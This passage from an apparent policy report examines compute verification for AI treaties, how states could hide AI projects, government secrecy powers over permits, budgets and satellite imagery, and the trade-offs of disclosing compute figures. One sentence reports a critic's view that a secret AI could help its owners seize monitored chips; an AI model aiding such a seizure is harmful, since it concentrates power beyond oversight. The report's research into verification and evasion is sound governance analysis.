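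Power monitoring has a larger part in these proposals, but only inside known data centers. A meter there could help show that the declared work accounts for all of a site's computing, but it would not reveal an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could tell training from other work by power use alone if a well-resourced state were trying to fool them. Temporary access to the code would make it easier to tell them apart.

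They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. These chips could still answer users' requests, because text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to install the limits but would not have to see any code.

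The technical layers need years of development. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centers and rely on means such as inspectors and satellites. The new verification tools would let the data centers restart. David is not an expert, but the conclusion agrees with Baker and colleagues, who consider the personnel-based layers the closest to ready.

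Other researchers also focus on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI depends on it. The paper suggests controlling the movement of chips, changing their design, or both. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable methods for international agreements on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, which are a harder case than data centers.

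Most of these methods need the cooperation of the country being inspected. The main exception is national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues say states may be able to use on their own. Without an agreement, a rival would depend mostly on its own intelligence agencies and on the satellite images and sales estimates that verification researchers treat as supplements or starting points.

### How much China could hide under a deal

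The AI Futures Project published the most specific estimate of how much a state could conceal. The estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, its scenario for Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to monitor AI chips and open up AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is for the hidden share at the start of the deal and assumes that the United States carries out its part of the policy competently.

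In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The estimate then corresponds to:

- Low end = 200 million × 0.1% = 200,000 H100e
- High end = 200 million × 1.4% = 2.8 million H100e

The group's median was about 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent, before it accounted for the chance of detection. In the branch of the story where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e.

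These are small shares of a very large total. The median exceeds the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site, and is not far below ChinaTalk's count of all the chips inside China. Even a project with 200,000 H100e could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 15 days, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

Such a project would be much easier to hide with more efficient chips. Computing capacity of 1.5 million H100e would use 1.2 GW of IT power with chips like Abilene's, but about 300 MW with the chips Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. As chips improve, a government could hide the same capacity in a smaller building.

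The estimate rests on the view that nearly all AI chips are in places that governments could monitor. Rodriguez and Cox write, in a summary of an interview about the plan, that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. The remaining 1 percent is about the size of the project that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. The first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

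The group doesn't expect such a project to overtake the open ones quickly, because it would have far less compute for research. In the scenario, about half the world's AI compute goes to research, so a project with 500,000 H100e would have a two-hundredth of the open projects' research compute. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the group's best guess that developers with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to get through a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

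That is a larger penalty than in Greenblatt's model, where the same shortage of compute makes a project with equal labor take about 2.8 times as long. One likely reason is that AI systems do much of the research during such an acceleration, so a project with fewer chips would have less research labor as well as fewer experiments.

Larsen acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. A hidden project could copy published algorithms and distill other developers' models, though how much it could gain from distillation is an open question. To limit the gains from copying, the plan would let the open projects add chips while regulators slow the development of new algorithms, because chips are harder to copy.

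### What the critics dispute

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario takes for granted the political change it depends on. The scenario's authors individually give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate about a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This limits where the estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent applies, though it doesn't refute it. Without the deal, China could build openly or secretly with no inspectors to worry about, and the hidden share could be much larger.

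One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's release considered covert projects less of a threat than the group did. The critic thought espionage had an over 70 percent chance of uncovering such a project and expected other countries to bomb it. The critic also expected the hidden chips to wear out, probably within about five years, and to be hard to replace. The critic doubted that the United States or China would even try a covert project if governments had agreed to restrict AI because they feared it.

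Another participant replied that each side would still have a reason to cheat, because it would gain power by secretly building more capable AI than the agreement allowed. Someone else said that the two governments could probably build covert projects with more computing and knowledge than outsiders could. All these views concern intentions and intelligence work, so counting cooling towers more accurately would not settle them.

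Davidson objects to the plan's growing stock of monitored chips, which he calls "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to AI research if the agreement broke down. The monitored chips might also make a hidden project more dangerous. The critic who discounted covert projects argued that a secret AI could help its owners seize some of these chips, which would give them far more computing than they had hidden.

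The estimate also counts a project as detected only when American officials have "unambiguous evidence" of it. Officials could have strong suspicions long before then, and they might act on those suspicions. But a false accusation could destroy the agreement, so they might instead wait for proof while the project continued.

### Three forms of project

The visibility of a state project depends on its form as well as its size. A government could build a giant new campus, divide the work among many small sites, or use existing commercial data centers.

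| Form | Satellite images | Sales and supply records | People likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| New giant campus | Show it from the first cleared land | Show very large purchases | Builders, suppliers and neighbors |
| Many small sites | Probably miss many of them | Show the same total, divided among buyers | Staff and contractors at every site |
| Existing commercial data centers | Show the buildings but not who uses them | May show nothing new | Company staff and some customers |

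A campus of several gigawatts is the easiest to measure. A government might delay its discovery by exempting it from public permits and keeping the contracts secret, but analysts would get plenty of leads from the construction of 50 or more large buildings.

Small sites are harder to recognize, and advances in distributed training have made it more practical to use them together. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth to train a model across several data centers. But at the scale Berg and Ho imagined, the government would need hundreds of sites, each with staff, deliveries and network connections. More people would know about the project and could leak it. Dividing the chips among many buildings also doesn't reduce the number the government has to buy.

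A project inside commercial data centers may leave no new physical footprint. Berg and Ho estimated that combining the country's existing AI computing under one organization would give it four to five times the capacity of the largest single project, even without new power plants. Satellite images taken before and after such a takeover could look the same, as they did when Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

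A project of this kind can't use more computing than outsiders have already counted, but that limit is far too high to be useful if the government takes only a few percent. A large takeover would be easier to infer because cloud companies would have less computing to sell, customers would face shortages or higher prices, and investors would ask why revenue had fallen.

Foreign governments can also use commercial data centers. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can't know how China is using its compute without seeing into cloud companies' operations. It recommends "know your customer" rules, which would require the companies to identify who rents their chips. These rules would help American officials monitor Chinese customers, but China would not learn from them how much computing the American government uses.

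This form is weak on security. Today's leading AI data centers are vulnerable to sabotage and to the theft of models, and sites under construction, including Stargate's, probably are too, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which covers the report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The report calls for "a new data center build" with security designed in from the start. It also warns that essential infrastructure takes years to build, so a government in a hurry would probably begin in commercial data centers whatever its long-term plans. On this account, the program would be most exposed to foreign spies while it was in the buildings that reveal least to a satellite.

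## What a government can withhold, and from whom

Analysts developed the methods described so far mainly by studying commercial sites, whose builders need permits and often report revenue to investors. A government could withhold many such records about its own project. In the United States, it would need several legal powers to do so, because each covers a different kind of record.

### Land, air permits and environmental reviews

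States and cities generally can't impose zoning rules or building permits on the federal government's own projects unless Congress allows it. If the Army built a data center on one of its bases, the county would have no building permit on file. Federal law (10 U.S.C. § 2667) also lets the armed forces lease spare land to companies, though a private tenant may still need local approval.

The NSA's Utah Data Center already stands on military land at Camp Williams, a National Guard training site. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to find places on its bases that it could lease to data center developers. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including the former uranium enrichment sites at Oak Ridge and at Paducah, Kentucky. Officials announced all of this, so it shows that the land is available but doesn't show that anyone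 has used it to hide a project.

Air permits are harder to avoid. Section 118 of the Clean Air Act requires federal agencies to follow federal, state and local pollution rules as a private company would. The president can exempt an agency's equipment if he finds this "in the paramount interest of the United States". Each exemption lasts at most a year, but he can renew it. He must report exemptions to Congress. He can't waive the federal standards for new equipment, which cover gas turbines. A private supplier's turbines probably wouldn't qualify for an exemption.

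No president is widely known to have used this power for a data center. The closest precedent is Groom Lake, the Air Force site in Nevada often called Area 51, whose former workers sued over the burning of hazardous waste there. In 1995 President Clinton used a similar clause in the federal waste law to exempt the site from any requirement to reveal classified information. But his order named the site, which confirmed that the government had something there to protect.

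Federal agencies must also study the environmental effects of major projects under the National Environmental Policy Act, and they normally publish the results. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy didn't have to publish a study of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because the information was classified. The Navy still had to consider the effects internally, but the Court accepted that judges couldn't check whether it had. The same reasoning could apply to a classified data center.

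### Budgets and contracts

The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of its spending, but Congress has allowed large exceptions. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency account for confidential spending with only a certificate from its director. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to challenge this secrecy.

The Defense Department can run a special access program, a classified program with extra limits on who may know about it. Section 119 of Title 10 requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees before starting one. If the secretary of defense decides that telling the full committees everything is too risky, he can limit some of the details to their chairs and senior minority members, about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress.

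Legislators can be unaware of what a building costs even when it is in plain view. In 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that they had not known how much the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, was spending on its new headquarters. The complex cost more than $300 million and stood near Dulles Airport, outside Washington.

A large AI project would be much harder to fit into a secret budget. Congress gave the intelligence agencies and military intelligence programs $106.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 1 GW site would cost 28 percent of that amount. The Apollo-sized project that Berg and Ho imagined, at $244 billion a year, would cost more than twice as much as the entire budget. Officials could classify each contract, but the published total would still rise sharply unless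 they withheld it too.

Secret purchases can also become public when a losing bidder protests. Federal procurement rules let an agency limit competition and skip the usual public notice if describing its needs would compromise national security. Yet the NSA's cloud-computing contract with Amazon, worth up to $10 billion, came to light in 2021 because Microsoft protested the award.

### Requests for records

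The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Its first exemption covers records that officials have properly classified "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy". Another protects confidential business information, which would help a government withhold records if it rented existing commercial data centers. A 1959 law gives the NSA broader protection, under which no other law requires it to disclose its activities.

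These exemptions apply to federal files. The Utah Data Center's water bills became public under state law because the NSA bought the water from a city. A government could try to keep such local records secret too. Section 130e of Title 10 lets the Defense Department withhold information that would reveal weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. This protection overrides state disclosure laws when the department shares the information with a local government. It is less clear whether a water or electricity bill would qualify.

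### Satellite images

Since 1992, American companies have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate imaging satellites. The licenses let the government order companies to withhold images for national security, a power called "shutter control". Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally invoked it. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Buying up all such coverage would be much harder now that many companies and countries operate these satellites.

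A separate law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996, lets federal agencies license satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise than" those already on sale. For years this meant pixels no smaller than two meters. In 2020 regulators lowered the limit to 40 centimeters because foreign companies were selling sharper images. Analysts can identify much of a data center's cooling equipment in 40-centimeter images but not in two-meter ones. Congress could pass a similar law for American sites, but its limit would also loosen whenever a foreign company sold sharper images.

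During the 2026 war with Iran, the government obtained a much larger restriction without giving an order. Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land every day with about 200 satellites. On March 6 it began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, as SpaceWar reported. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On April 4 it began withholding images indefinitely. According to Shakil (2026), Planet said the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Vantor, another large provider, also restricted its images but denied receiving a specific request.

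SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored access. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described restrictions in November over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

Informal requests have an advantage for officials, because a company that agrees to one can withhold more than an order would require. Under the rules adopted in 2020, ordered restrictions must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". A company may also find a request hard to refuse when the government is a major customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate imagery companies with government contracts.

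On May 26 the US government also asked the European Union to delay releasing images from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites, and in July the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes the area covered as the Gulf region, while the mapping blog Malagis specifies part of the Gulf of Oman. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that by November images of Gaza and the West Bank were also delayed by 24 hours.

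None of these measures was aimed at data centers, but the American restrictions affected them. Planet's limits covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where the Federation of American Scientists had studied the Ajman data center. Most customers could not have bought Planet's new images of that site in the spring of 2026. They could still have used the free European images that the Federation relied on for much of its timeline, and a one-day delay hardly matters for a building that takes two years to construct.

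To hide an American site from commercial satellites, the government would have to start withholding images before builders cleared the land, and continue for years. A permanent gap in the images might attract attention. Officials could also restrict photographs taken closer to the ground, because Section 795 of Title 18 makes it a crime to photograph designated military installations without permission. Critics of the NSA nevertheless flew an airship over the Utah Data Center in 2014 and photographed it.

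### The same sources in China

China's government publishes less, so it has less to withdraw. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defense. Rules on government information, revised in 2019, bar officials from releasing anything that might endanger national security, economic security or social stability. Officials could apply these categories to almost any large AI site.

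Governments don't always withhold information when they can. Local officials, for example, announced the completion of one building at Huawei's Horinger campus. Beijing also couldn't stop foreign researchers from buying satellite images of the campus. A Chinese reporter who assembled the same evidence would face a greater risk, because the counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests".

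Each government can therefore close its own records and put pressure on its own companies, but has little control over the other's satellites.

### What Iran could see and American reporters couldn't

The Iran war is the best recent test of who loses most when public satellite images become unavailable. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and several outlets reported that it also received images from China and targeting data from Russia. Iran may have used American images without anyone noticing, but it clearly didn't depend on them.

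Early in the war, American reporters used commercial images to show that the United States had probably struck an Iranian elementary school, killing about 175 people. President Trump denied responsibility for the attack. After the restrictions began, Washington Post reporters used photographs published by Iranian media to measure damage to American bases. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that they found 128 of these images and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images. The reporters documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

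The public could thus recover some of what it had lost, but only because the enemy chose to publish its images. This would be harder for a data center. Sentinel-2 images can confirm major damage to a building but are too coarse to count cooling fans. Reporters would need sharper images from a foreign company such as Airbus, which might also agree to a government's request to withhold them.

In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, said that Planet's decision seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. The evidence about Iran's other sources supports her view. Such restrictions should affect China even less, because it has far more satellites than Iran.

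*America's Superintelligence Project* argues that China may at times understand OpenAI's latest advances better than the US government does, because Chinese agents are free to spy on American companies and US agencies are not. Its investigators interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. The claim is about models rather than the size of data centers, but a rival that could steal a model could probably also find out how many chips its developer had.

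### How much open research helps a rival

A government could object that open research helps even a rival that has its own satellites. The Cold War offers some support for this, since Reeves could not have interpreted his photograph of the Urals control room without Soviet newspapers and journals. Today, a foreign agency can get the coordinates of large AI sites from a free database instead of searching for them.

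Satellite images are cheap by the standards of a rival's intelligence agency, so the agency would save little money. The time saved could matter more, because the largest AI sites grow quickly. But the agency would mainly learn sooner about sites it was likely to find anyway, especially if they used hundreds of megawatts.

A public estimate could also make a rival more confident in its own. Suppose that its agency puts a site at 200 MW of IT power, and that the estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If an equally good public estimate gave the same figure, and the two had unrelated errors, the factor would shrink:

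- Combined factor = 1.4^(1/√2) ≈ 1.27
- Range before = 143 to 280 MW
- Range after ≈ 158 to 254 MW

That is a modest improvement, and it would be smaller in practice because two analysts who count the same fans and use similar product specifications will make many of the same mistakes. A rival would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a permit listing the cooling towers' capacity.

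Closing American sources would not remove all of this help. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US government's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply images of the areas American companies withhold, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* cites a calculation that the world's commercial imaging satellites could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours.

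The objection applies more strongly to smaller states and armed groups, which may have no satellites and few agents. For them, a public map of data centers could be the main source of information for an attack. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would be enough to stop enemies from using commercial images for targeting in the Iran war. But a data center doesn't move, so an attacker could use a year-old image. Keeping its location from such a group would mean withholding the images from the public indefinitely.

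## Whether official disclosure of scale would be cheap

If secrecy keeps more from a government's own public than from a major rival, the government might lose little by publishing the size of its AI program. The argument runs:

1. Rival governments can already estimate the program's scale.
2. An official figure would therefore add little to what they know.
3. The same figure would add a lot to what the public and the legislature know.
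4. The government should therefore publish it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because publication might do other harm, such as helping an attacker, and a private briefing for legislators might do almost as much good.

### What rivals can already estimate

AI companies offer the best test of the first premise, because outsiders estimate their capacity much as a rival would estimate a government's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025:

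| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top ÷ bottom of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |

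The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise, probably because most of its chips were in its own Memphis data centers, which analysts had studied closely. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because Epoch AI doesn't know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other work.

A government with its own giant campus would be in SpaceXAI's position. If it used part of several commercial data centers instead, its position would be closer to Google DeepMind's, and rivals might not know that the project existed. The first premise is therefore sound for a large campus but doubtful for rented chips. Spies could narrow the range of estimates in either case, but the public can't tell by how much.

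### What a rival would learn from an official figure

OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have disclosed its total power over several years. It reported about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The top of the estimated range for its computing capacity is still 1.7 times the bottom. Much of that uncertainty is probably about which chips use the power. A government that published only its total power would leave a rival with the same uncertainty, but a count of its chips by model would remove most of it.

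The second premise is false when outsiders' estimates have been wrong. Anthropic's statement that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP surprised people who follow the subject closely. backslashN called it "really bad news" for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. One likely disadvantage is that rivals now know how good a model can be at that level of compute, so they can judge whether their own methods are behind, though they still don't know Anthropic's methods.

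The same surprise made the disclosure useful to regulators. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own would miss some capable models. According to IT之家, he said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that threshold. He wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. If outsiders had already known the figure, publishing it would have disadvantaged Anthropic less, but regulators would also have learned less from it.

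For physical capacity, a government could reduce the benefit to rivals by publishing late. Outside estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4, and the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months. At that rate:

- Growth in 3.4 months = 2^(3.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.4

If a government published a figure four months late, the project might by then have grown by more than the error in a rival's own estimate. The delay would matter less for an annual budget debate. A rival could still use the old figure by extrapolating from it or looking for new buildings.

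A rival could also use an exact figure for one site to correct its estimates of others, as Epoch AI did when it tuned its cooling model on sites with known capacity. A national total would be much less useful for this, and rounding it would make it even less useful.

### What an official figure adds at home

The first and third premises are in tension. If open research can reveal a project's scale, citizens can look up the same estimates as foreign governments. An official number may not be much more precise than those estimates, in which case it would have to be useful for some other reason.

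One is certainty. An official figure could settle which chips belong to the project, including those in buildings that the government doesn't own.

Disclosure would also give legislators a baseline, so they could compare this year's capacity with last year's and ask what the growth cost. This works only if officials count the same things each time, which may not have been true of China's national totals. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes in rules based on cost or compute. They propose seven principles for standards that are harder to game and that companies in different countries can apply consistently. A law on government disclosure would need to specify, at a minimum, the date, the numerical precision and whether to include rented or idle chips.

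Finally, an official figure makes someone in government accountable for it. A minister can dismiss an outside estimate as speculation, and nobody in government has to explain why it rose. If the minister has signed the figure, legislators can question it and punish a deliberate falsehood. A foreign intelligence agency gains almost nothing from this accountability because it cares about whether the number is right, not who is responsible for it. This difference is the best argument that disclosure helps the public more than a rival.

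A classified briefing could also give legislators certainty and a baseline. But in the most restricted American programs, only about a dozen members of Congress may receive the full details, and they can't debate those details in public. Independent analysts couldn't check what officials had told those members. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for much tighter security for AI research, but it also calls for "robust oversight" of any national project because superintelligence would concentrate power. It compares the oversight mechanisms to the nuclear chain of command. Classified briefings might support some of that oversight, though voters would have to take its quality on trust.

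### Attacks and addresses

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in response to the American military campaign against Iran. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, water damage from the fire suppression systems, and interrupted power. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

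If that was the reason, the building's use mattered as well as its location. A government that confirmed which data center housed its AI project could make the building a target even if its address had been public for years.

An attack might also be cheap. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a November 2024 visit to a data center by its investigators and former special forces operators. One operator thought a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. The report concludes from these conversations that someone could shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. These figures are untested expert judgments.

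The investigators published the cost of the attack to show how serious the problem was, but redacted the method. A government could likewise publish a program's totals and withhold its addresses. An attacker couldn't locate a target just from knowing that a program uses 3 GW across the country. The total would reveal a location only if few sites were large enough to account for it, and in that case officials could publish a range or include smaller facilities in the count.

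Legislators would need slightly more detail about computing overseas. Brookings warns that a host country could gain leverage over the United States if much American AI infrastructure were on its territory. A government could publish the percentage of its capacity that is abroad without naming a city or a building. Naming the host country would be riskier if it had only a few large data centers.

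Withholding addresses gives little protection, because large data centers are expensive to conceal. One operator told the investigators that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest version of the attack. Brookings lists stronger measures, including reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defenses, but cautions that they are expensive and might not stop repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

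### Whether figures would speed up a race

Rivals might respond to an official figure by spending more. Within days of the Stargate announcement in January 2025, China announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) investment in AI infrastructure. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests that Chinese investments on this scale could be a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy.

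The timing is weak evidence that disclosure caused the investment, since officials are unlikely to have planned so large a program in a few days. Stargate was also a promise to spend $500 billion. A dry annual report on chips already installed might have less effect than a public promise to build the largest project in the world.

Accurate figures could also calm a rival that was overestimating its competitor. In January 2026, anyone who believed Elon Musk's claim about Colossus 2 would have thought the site had nearly three times the power its visible cooling could support. An audited figure would have corrected this. But if a project was larger than the rival had thought, disclosure could speed up the race.

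Disclosure can also prompt others to disclose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their AI. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in December, writing that he was "responding in kind", though he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

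Two American companies can exchange charts much more easily than two rival governments can exchange military secrets. Still, a government could limit its loss from a failed offer by starting with a figure that its rival can already estimate, then offering more detail if the rival does the same.

### Checking for false figures

A government that wanted to mislead rivals could publish a false number, perhaps to appear weaker or to discourage competition. Outside analysts can use their estimates to detect large lies about known sites. If they estimated a site's IT power at 200 MW, they would have good reason to suspect an official figure of 100 MW, but not one of 160 MW.

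They could check a total more closely if their errors at different sites partly canceled out. For nine sites of equal size with unrelated errors, the usual factor of 1.4 would fall to about 1.12:

- Combined factor = 1.4^(1/√9) ≈ 1.12

In practice, shared mistakes would make it larger.

A government can't truthfully claim fewer chips than its known sites contain, or more than the world's factories could have supplied to it. These limits are often far apart. Sites in Epoch AI's database hold less than half of the world's AI computing, so a government could leave a hidden site out of its total without contradicting any outside estimate.

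Compute is still easier to check than most other parts of AI development. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to the United Nations paper on verification, it is or will soon be possible to check both the amount of compute and its allocation. But an auditor needs access to the machines or their records to verify the allocation.

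Rival governments would probably not rely on public totals alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifying only aggregates, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. The paper concerns agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where a cheater could gain a strategic advantage. A published total is better suited to holding a government to account at home, where courts, auditors and journalists can follow up on discrepancies.

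### Audited reports of compute use

The AI Futures Project proposed a more demanding form of disclosure in November 2026. Dean and Larsen designed these Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures for AI companies. A company would first log everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and usually the text itself.

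The company would convert the chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories. Any work that made models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. The company would then publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two invented disclosures, one for a company racing ahead and the other for a company that has slowed down:

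| Use of compute | Racing ahead | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The two companies could look identical from outside, but their AI would improve at very different speeds. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year.

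Each report would also describe a random sample of projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research, perhaps 30 of them, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a company had mislabeled 10 percent of this compute, the chance that at least one such project would appear in the sample is:

- 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If it had mislabeled only 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize the project from its description. Frequent reports would help, because a company that cheated for months would be sampled many times.

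Dean and Larsen worry especially that companies could cheat by doing research on computers outside the count or by classifying capabilities work as something else. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, so that a false statement is easier to punish. Companies could first include the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures, where misreporting carries more serious penalties. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for errors.

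Even with good auditing, a company could do some work in secret. The proposal's best version aims for an error of about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of all compute, a company with Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 could hide about 71,000 H100e. Under the assumptions used for Horinger, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 41 days. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

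A government would have to adapt the method. The auditors would need security clearances and independence from the project's leaders. If the project used commercial data centers, the reports would also need to identify government work, because the proposed categories only describe what the chips are used for. Otherwise, a company could report its research share accurately without revealing that most of the research was for the state.

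### Which figures to publish

The possible disclosures differ in both cost and value:

| Disclosure | What outsiders can already estimate | What a rival would gain | Value for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | A campus fairly well, a share of rented buildings poorly | Little for a campus | Shows growth and likely demands on the grid |
| Total chips | Companies' capacity, often within a factor of two | A better estimate of capacity, especially with chip types | Gives auditors a total to account for |
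| Spending | Companies' costs from leaks, accounts and capacity | Little for a campus, more for rented chips | Lets legislators judge the cost |
| Largest training run | Very little | A clue to how efficient its methods are | Helps apply legal thresholds |
| Share used for research | Mostly guesswork | A clue to its priorities and future speed | Shows how hard the project is trying to improve its AI |

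The figures that are least risky to release are mostly those that outsiders can already estimate. A rival that has photographed a campus would learn little from its official power capacity, but legislators would also learn little from that figure about what the campus is doing. They would learn much more about the project's direction from the share of its compute used for research. If Tadepalli is right that research compute drives much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a rival would find that share useful too.

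METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator may have to withhold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers knew what they were taking on trust. But they couldn't judge the evidence themselves, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

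Publishing only simple percentages reduces the conflict between usefulness and secrecy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it used 6 percent of its research compute for safety work in one week of July, and that about 12 percent went to AI-driven research that week. Anthropic published these figures two months later. A rival can't work out the number of chips or which experiments the company ran from the percentages alone. Legislators could still use them to ask whether safety work was keeping up with AI-driven research. A government could publish similar percentages and let cleared auditors examine the records behind them.

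Disclosing the compute used in the largest training run is harder to justify as a priority. The figure can reveal how efficient secret methods are, as Anthropic's disclosure did, and Epoch AI considers it an increasingly weak guide to capability. A government might do better to tell its auditors whenever a run crosses a legal threshold, without publishing the exact amount.

Spending looks like the best bargain for a campus. Legislators need the figure to do their jobs, and a rival that knows the campus's power can already estimate its cost. For a project that rents chips, the same budget line would reveal much more. At the rate of roughly $2 per H100e-hour implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025, a rival could calculate:

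- Capacity rented for $10 billion a year = $10 billion ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 570,000 H100e

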